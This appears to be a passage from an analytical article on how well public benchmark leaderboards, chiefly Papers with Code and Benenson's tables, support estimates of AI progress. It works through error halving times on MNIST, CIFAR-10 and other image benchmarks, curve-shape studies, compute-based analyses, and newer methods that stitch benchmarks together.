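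The tables may have added to the imbalance. Of the 20 popular datasets, 35% had a leaderboard set up by their creators, while none of the unpopular ones did. A public ranking may draw researchers to a dataset, but creators who make the effort to run one may also have made a better dataset.

### Recording every result

Timmer and colleagues propose that tables list every reported result, including baselines, variants and ablations (tests in which researchers remove one part of a system to see what it contributes). Each row would also have more metadata, such as the network's design and hyperparameters. A reader could then filter the CIFAR-10 table for networks with fewer than a million weights, or see that a network with 1,202 layers did worse than one with 110. The table could also show any published averages.

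The proposal would not recover unpublished work, and it would take a lot of work to carry out. Timmer and colleagues note that the careful SciLead tables are small because one person annotated them by hand. Software could help, but many language models can't produce all the results for a longer table at once, and they extract numbers least reliably. A site on the scale of Papers with Code would also have to process tens of thousands of papers. The longer tables would be harder to read, too.

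Building the full set of tables by hand would take roughly 6,700 hours, or between three and four working years, not counting the time to enter hyperparameters. This assumes that each of the 70,559 entries on Papers with Code would become six, as the residual network paper's entry would on CIFAR-10, for a total of about 423,000 rows. It also assumes the speed of a person in the test by Wu and colleagues, who took about 19 minutes to build a 20-row table.

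Ott and colleagues suggest that conferences use their editorial guidelines to encourage researchers to submit their own results to Papers with Code. If conferences required this for every accepted paper, a method ranked twentieth would be as likely to appear in a table as the one ranked first. Submission was still voluntary when the site closed.

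## Trend: whether the tables can support a long-run curve

A table can be good enough for finding the current record but still be a poor basis for measuring how fast the record improved. A trend estimate needs every record, with a reliable date for each, but it doesn't need results that never held first place. The protocol has to stay roughly the same, because otherwise extra training data or repeated test passes look like progress. The table must also cover the whole period, since a partial curve gives the rate only for the years it includes.

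The remaining condition is that equal steps on the scale should mean similar amounts of improvement. Accuracy in percentage points fails this test. A rise from 80% to 85% removes a quarter of a system's mistakes, while a rise from 94% to 99% removes five-sixths of them. A common remedy is to plot the error rate on a logarithmic scale, where every halving counts the same. If the best error falls from *e*₁ to *e*₂ in *T* years at a constant rate, then

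error halving time = *T* × ln 2 ÷ ln(*e*₁ ÷ *e*₂)

### The MNIST curve

Six of the 50 MNIST rows in *Classification datasets results* set a record. Benenson gives only years, so the dates below are those Eckersley and Nasser added. The first three dates are placeholders for the year.

| Date | Best error | Mistakes on 10,000 digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2002 | 0.56% | 56 |
| 1 July 2003 | 0.40% | 40 |
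| 1 July 2006 | 0.39% | 39 |
| 1 March 2010 | 0.35% | 35 |
| 16 June 2012 | 0.23% | 23 |
| 16 June 2013 | 0.21% | 21 |

The first and last records are 10.96 years apart, so the error's halving time is 10.96 × 0.693 ÷ ln(0.56 ÷ 0.21), or about 7.7 years. A straight line fitted to all six records on a logarithmic scale gives 9.3 years. The two estimates differ because the rate was far from constant. The halving time was about 35 years between 2003 and March 2010, and 4.5 years from then until June 2013.

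The page by LeCun and colleagues goes back further. Its best result from 1998 is an error of 0.7%, from several LeNet-4 networks combined by boosting, which trains each new network mainly on the examples that the earlier ones got wrong. Starting the curve in November 1998, when the paper appeared, lengthens it to 14.6 years and the halving time to 8.4 years. The true start may be earlier still, since Yadav and Bottou date the dataset to 1994.

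LeCun and colleagues also list a 2011 record that both later tables lack, an error of 0.27% from a committee of seven networks. Without it, two smaller improvements look like one large jump in 2012. The halving time doesn't change, because it depends only on the two ends of the curve.

The curve is flat from June 2013 until the table ends in January 2016. Missing results probably don't fully explain this, because in 2018 researchers at the University of Virginia reported an error of 0.18%, only three fewer misclassified digits than DropConnect five years earlier. Some of the test digits are barely legible, so the error may never reach zero. Nobody knows how many are impossible to read, but if ten of the 10,000 are, the avoidable error fell from 0.46% to 0.11%, and its halving time was 5.3 years instead of 7.7.

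Chance adds more uncertainty, because the last record is based on only 21 mistakes. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is about √(1/56 + 1/21), or 0.26, which gives a 95% interval for the halving time of roughly 5 to 16 years. Both systems classified the same digits, so the true interval is probably somewhat narrower.

### The CIFAR-10 curve and its plateau

The record error rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 20% in July 2011 to 3.47% at the end of February 2015, 3.66 years later. The halving time is 3.66 × 0.693 ÷ ln(20 ÷ 3.47), or about 1.4 years. Luck matters much less here because both records involve hundreds of mistakes, and the same calculation gives an interval of about 1.4 to 1.5 years. A line fitted to all nine records gives a halving time of 1.9 years.

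An error of half a year in the first date changes the halving time by 14% for CIFAR-10 but by only 5% for MNIST, because the MNIST curve is three times as long. With Benenson's years alone, the CIFAR-10 curve spans four years and its halving time is 1.6 years.

A program that counts the human score in Benenson's table as a system's result would get a far worse answer. That score is 94%, dated 2011, so the record would start at 6% error and no system would beat it until 2015, giving a halving time of 5.1 years.

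The curve also starts late. The dataset dates from 2009, and *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) mentions 78.9% accuracy from a 2010 manuscript by Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton. If that result dates from mid-2010, the halving time up to February 2015 becomes 1.8 years.

At the other end, the table that Eckersley and Nasser continued until July 2017 stays at 3.47% for its last 28 months, but it is missing records from that period. DenseNet improved on 3.47% by a single image in 2016, and Shake-Shake reached 2.86% in May 2017. As recorded, the whole table has a halving time of 2.4 years. Even with the missing records added, progress between February 2015 and May 2017 was slow, with a halving time of about eight years.

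Much of that slowness comes from a change in testing protocol. Graham's 3.47% needed 100 passes over each test picture, which put the record ahead of what ordinary testing could reach. Without that result, the record for February 2015 is the All Convolutional Net's 4.41%, which Wide ResNet and DenseNet improved on in 2016 and Shake-Shake in 2017. The longest period without a new record then shrinks to about 15 months, and the halving time falls from eight years to 3.6.

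Later results show that there was still plenty of room for improvement on CIFAR-10. In July 2020, Thompson and colleagues listed a network called BiT-L at 99.3% accuracy, an error of 0.7%. BiT-L was first trained on millions of photographs outside CIFAR-10, so its score also reflects a change in training data. The same table gives 99.3 and 93.60 as the top-1 and top-5 accuracy for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the system's five best guesses, so it can't be lower than top-1. The 93.60 is probably BiT-L's accuracy on CIFAR-100.

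| CIFAR-10 curve | Span | Error halving time |
|---|---|---|
| table up to its last record | July 2011 to February 2015 | 1.4 years |
| the same, with the 2010 result added | mid-2010 to February 2015 | 1.8 years |
| table up to its last row | July 2011 to July 2017 | 2.4 years |
| with Shake-Shake added | July 2011 to May 2017 | 2.1 years |
| with BiT-L added | July 2011 to July 2020 | 1.9 years |

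All five estimates are for the same benchmark, and the longest halving time is about 70% longer than the shortest. By all five estimates, though, error halved several times faster on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

### Six halving times for one task

A curve longer than the life of one benchmark has to join several. The gap between MNIST and CIFAR-10 shows how risky this is, and the other image classification tables kept by Eckersley and Nasser confirm it. The next table uses each benchmark's first row and last record, with top-5 error for ImageNet.

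| Benchmark | First error | Last record | Error halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.56%, July 2002 | 0.21%, June 2013 | 7.7 years |
| STL-10 | 39.9%, December 2011 | 22.21%, November 2016 | 5.8 years |
| CIFAR-100 | 45.77%, June 2012 | 22.71%, May 2016 | 3.9 years |
| SVHN | 4.9%, July 2012 | 1.69%, October 2015 | 2.1 years |
| ImageNet | 28.19%, August 2010 | 2.25%, July 2017 | 1.9 years |
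| CIFAR-10 | 20.0%, July 2011 | 3.47%, February 2015 | 1.4 years |

Although every row is for an image classification task and five of the six curves cover roughly the same years, the halving times differ by a factor of more than five. This is partly because the MNIST curve starts much earlier, but over the period of the CIFAR-10 curve, July 2011 to February 2015, the MNIST halving time was 5.0 years, more than three times CIFAR-10's.

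If a curve follows MNIST until July 2011 and then switches to CIFAR-10, its halving time falls from about 13 years to 1.4 years. This ninefold acceleration comes mostly from changing benchmarks.

Averaging is safer, but the result depends on which benchmarks are included. The average of the six rates, in halvings per year, corresponds to a halving time of 2.7 years. Without MNIST and STL-10 it is 2.1 years, and without CIFAR-10 and ImageNet it is 3.9 years. Volunteer-run tables have no rule for choosing benchmarks, so the average partly reflects the volunteers' preferences.

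Twenty papers appear in both the MNIST and the CIFAR-10 tables on Benenson's page, but they are a weak basis for joining the curves. Researchers usually trained a separate network for each dataset, often under a different protocol, so a paper's two entries usually describe different systems. The DropConnect paper ranks first on MNIST and 26th on CIFAR-10.

### Sorting a thousand curves by shape

Ott and colleagues studied the usual shape of record curves rather than estimating a rate. They used the record curves on Papers with Code that had at least five entries spread over at least a year, which left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks. A benchmark can have several curves because each metric gets its own. Nearly half of the 3,765 benchmarks in the study had results from fewer than three dates.

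The researchers filled the days between records with the last known value, rescaled each curve to run from 0 to 1, and stretched or shrank them all to a common length. They then sorted the curves into three groups using a self-organising map, a kind of neural network that places similar items close together.

| Shape | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| early gains, then little change | 378 | 35% |
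| little change, then a late burst | 241 | 22% |

This preparation makes very different benchmarks comparable but removes information about the size and speed of the improvement. A curve that gained a third of a point in eleven years and one that gained 16 points in four can end up with the same shape. Filling gaps with the last known value also makes missing records look like periods without progress. The CIFAR-10 table up to July 2017 would be flat for the last 39% of its length and would probably be placed in the second group.

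Adding Shake-Shake would hardly help, because the curve had already made 96% of its accuracy gains by February 2015 and would still look saturated. On a logarithmic error scale, the same data show 90% of the gains by then, but only 52% if BiT-L is added. So whether a curve looks saturated depends on both the scale and the records included.

Ott and colleagues also measured each new record by its relative improvement:

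*r*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − *R*ᵢ₋₁) ÷ (*M* − *A*)

Here *R*ᵢ is the new record, *R*ᵢ₋₁ the previous one, *A* the first result on the benchmark and *M* the last record. The values for one benchmark add up to 1. The researchers mapped these values by task and month to show when progress came in bursts. On the language map, large improvements cluster around 2018 and 2019. The next table applies the formula to the CIFAR-10 curve and compares the results with each record's share of the fall in log error.

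| Record | Accuracy | Relative improvement | Share of the fall in log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2012 | 88.79% | 53% | 33% |
| December 2012 | 90.5% | 10% | 9% |
| June 2013 | 90.68% | 1% | 1% |
| April 2014 | 91.2% | 3% | 3% |
| July 2014 | 91.78% | 4% | 4% |
| September 2014 | 93.72% | 12% | 15% |
| 15 February 2015 | 95.59% | 11% | 20% |
| 28 February 2015 | 96.53% | 6% | 14% |

More than half of the progress, measured by relative improvement, came in the first step. On the logarithmic scale, the last two records together account for as much progress as the first one.

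The formula is even more misleading for comparing benchmarks. DropConnect's MNIST record removed two errors out of 10,000 test images, and fractional max-pooling's CIFAR-10 record removed 94. Both count as a relative improvement of 5.7%, because MNIST's total gain in that time was only 0.35 points. Each new record also changes the percentages for earlier ones. Adding BiT-L to the CIFAR-10 table raises *M* − *A* from 16.53 to 19.3 points and lowers the first step from 53% to 46%. A benchmark with only two records always has a single improvement of 100%, however small the gain.

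### Do aggregate patterns survive missing records?

Ott and colleagues knew that Papers with Code had only about a third of the record results, but they judged this "sufficient to allow for meaningful aggregated analyses", presumably because gaps in individual tables should average out over hundreds of benchmarks. One way to test this is to keep every third of the nine records in the CIFAR-10 curve, which gives three thinned tables.

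| Records kept | Error halving time |
|---|---|
| 1st, 4th and 7th | 1.9 years |
| 2nd, 5th and 8th | 2.0 years |
| 3rd, 6th and 9th | 1.5 years |

The full curve gives 1.4 years. Losing two-thirds of the records makes progress look slower, but the error is at most about 40%, which is small compared with the fivefold differences between benchmarks. An average rate can therefore be fairly accurate even with patchy data, if the gaps are evenly spread.

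The shapes are less reliable. None of the three thinned tables has the five entries that Ott and colleagues required. If a table includes each record independently with a probability of one-third, a benchmark with nine real records has a 14% chance of having at least five in its table. The chance is 60% with 15 records, about the average in their audit, and 99% with 30. The 654 benchmarks are therefore mostly ones that researchers worked on intensively, and the three shares may not hold for the rest.

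Real gaps are also unevenly spread. The missing CIFAR records are all from the end of the period, after Benenson had stopped checking entries. On CIFAR-100, the table's last record of 22.71% leaves the curve flat for its final year. The curve's halving time up to the last row is 4.9 years, or 3.2 years with Shake-Shake's 15.85% added. If many volunteers lost interest in the same way, some of the 378 curves in the second group reflect neglected tables.

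Counts per year have a similar problem. Koch and colleagues found that the site's coverage of conference papers was 77% higher for 2020 than for 2015. If coverage of results rose as much, a constant number of new results per year would look like 77% growth. Ott and colleagues found that activity on language benchmarks rose sharply in 2017 and 2018, but part of that rise could come from better coverage.

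They write that their analyses mainly describe how researchers use benchmarks, not how fast AI is gaining abilities. The defence is reasonable for that narrower purpose, especially for comparisons between tasks in the same year.

Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021), in *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, avoided thin tables by choosing only 25 popular benchmarks from Papers with Code. These had around 2,000 results, or about 80 per benchmark, compared with a site average of six in 2023. They linked the results to their papers and looked at which groups of collaborators set the records. According to Ott and colleagues, they found that long-term partnerships between universities and large technology companies dominated. Choosing dense tables makes the curves more trustworthy, but the findings apply only to well-known benchmarks. If a record is missing, credit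 for the improvement can still go to whoever published the next listed one.

### Studies that rebuilt the data

Researchers who needed more than the shape of a curve did not rely on the leaderboards alone. Thompson and colleagues searched arXiv by task and benchmark name, collected 1,058 papers, read them by hand and cross-checked the scores against Papers with Code. They took each paper's year and month from its arXiv number. This is much better than a placeholder date, but the number gives the date of the first version, and researchers sometimes improve their scores in later ones, as the Wide ResNet paper seems to have done. The example Thompson and colleagues give, a paper from November 2018, is a fifth version.

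A curve of scores against time can't show how much of the progress came from computing power, since researchers with bigger budgets may set records without better ideas. For ImageNet, one analysis estimated that computing grew with about the ninth power of performance, defined as one divided by the error rate, so halving the error would take about 500 times as much computing. Computing power explained 43% of the variation in scores, and adding a time trend explained another 12%. Based on that trend, three years of better methods improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in computing, which is equivalent to doubling computing every 11 months.

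Thompson and colleagues also dropped CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and speech recognition from their analysis because too few models had enough detail to work out how much computing they used. For CIFAR-10, they found 72 papers with 91 models, but only three of the models had enough detail. Even for ImageNet, only 62 of 166 models did.

The remaining data could not settle how the trend would continue. A polynomial and an exponential curve fitted the ImageNet data about equally well, but reaching an error of 5% would take 10¹⁹ billion operations on the polynomial curve and 10²⁷ billion on the exponential, a hundred million times as many. Extending a halving time into the future carries the same risk, because it assumes that the rate stays constant.

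Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, extended this ImageNet data under stricter inclusion rules. Their 124 models include at most three of the top models from any paper, so that a paper with many variants would not dominate. They left out networks designed by a program, because these probably respond differently to more computing, and re-implementations of older models, whose reported scores they found unreliable.

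Instead of following the record, Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a model to every result:

logit(accuracy) = logit(σ(*C*) × σ(*D*)) + noise

Here σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), and the logit is its inverse. *C* is the effective computing budget, which grows with the logarithm of the actual computing and with the year. *D* is the equivalent for training images. The year terms capture better methods, which achieved more in later years with the same computing or data. The protocol doesn't need to hold computing and data fixed, because the model includes both as measured variables.

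*The Current State of the Art in Deep Learning for Image Classification* (Byerly, Kalganova and Ott) reviewed the 40 best ImageNet scores on Papers with Code. The highest, 90.88%, came from a network that had also trained on three billion other images. The highest score without extra images was 87.1%, which ranked 26th. A single curve of record scores would mix results obtained with and without extra training images.

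Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that better methods halved the computing needed for a given accuracy every nine months, with a 95% interval from about four to 25 months. They used 124 models whose computing figures were checked by hand, but these were too few and too concentrated in later years to show whether the pace had changed, so the estimate assumes a constant rate. A table with six to nine records is also too small to show a change of pace.

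An earlier study, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), re-implemented 15 popular models to measure how much computing a network needed to match AlexNet, the winner of the 2012 ImageNet contest. It found that the amount fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months.

The two groups also disagree about method. Erdil and Besiroglu object that an old model re-implemented in modern software runs more efficiently than the original did, so the comparison misses part of the progress. They also object that the result depends on the accuracy chosen as the target. In their own model, the halving time is 7.7 months at 60% accuracy and 0.7 months at 88%, since early methods could hardly reach 88% with any amount of computing. Re-implementation does give Hernandez and Brown a uniform protocol, which published scores lack. The wide interval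 around the nine-month estimate easily includes 16 months, so the data don't show which estimate is closer.

Other measures of progress depend on the same choices. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) cites work finding that the amount of data the best systems needed to reach a given score halved every 5 to 18 months, depending on the field and the score.

### How newer estimates get their scores

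Joining curves has become a more pressing problem since the old tables stopped. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so almost no single benchmark can show a long trend.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, proposed a way to stitch benchmarks together. The researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, give each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope α:

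score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope reflects how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. This addresses the problem with MNIST and CIFAR-10, because a point of accuracy no longer has to mean the same thing on both. The method works only if the same models have been tested on several benchmarks, so Ho and colleagues left out every model tested on three or fewer.

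Their data contain 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That covers only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, but it averages nearly 35 scores per benchmark. The method explains an average of 71% of the variation for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40. Most of the old leaderboards would have been far too small for this method.

Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself, using the same set-up each time and testing many of the same models on most of them. For other benchmarks it collects outside scores, where testers often used a different scaffold (the software and instructions around a model) for each model. Running the tests itself costs more, but it keeps the protocol fixed, lets Epoch AI fill gaps, and gives weaker models scores that might never have been published. Sotabench had tried to do the same for the old benchmarks.

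On the stitched scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). A later version of the scale also shows a change in the rate of improvement, which Erdil and Besiroglu could not test for. Epoch AI reports that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models trained to reason at length appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training.

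The method's main weakness is that it describes each model with a single number. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. A stitched curve can therefore still depend on the mix of benchmarks, though much less than an average of raw scores does.

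Other researchers still rely on published leaderboards. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 language benchmarks and found that a benchmark could have several leaderboards with different set-ups, and that many leaderboards were out of date or lacked new models. It gave preference to well-known, recent leaderboards that verified their results.

They distinguish saturation from stagnation. In both cases the top models are too close to tell apart, but a benchmark is saturated only if their scores are also near the highest that anyone could reach. Akhtar and colleagues measure the closeness of the top five scores with an index:

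saturation index = exp(−(gap ÷ standard error of the gap)²)

The gap is the difference between the first and fifth scores. The standard error uses the square root of the number of test questions instead of the number itself, so that very large test sets don't dominate. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which counts as high.

The same formula gives an index of 0.99 for Benenson's MNIST table, which agrees with its flat curve. It gives 0.84 for the CIFAR-10 table at the end of July 2017, which also counts as high, yet three years later BiT-L made about a fifth as many mistakes as the best system in that table. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the index can't distinguish a temporary plateau from a lasting one until scores rise again. They recommend future work with continuous data to make that distinction.
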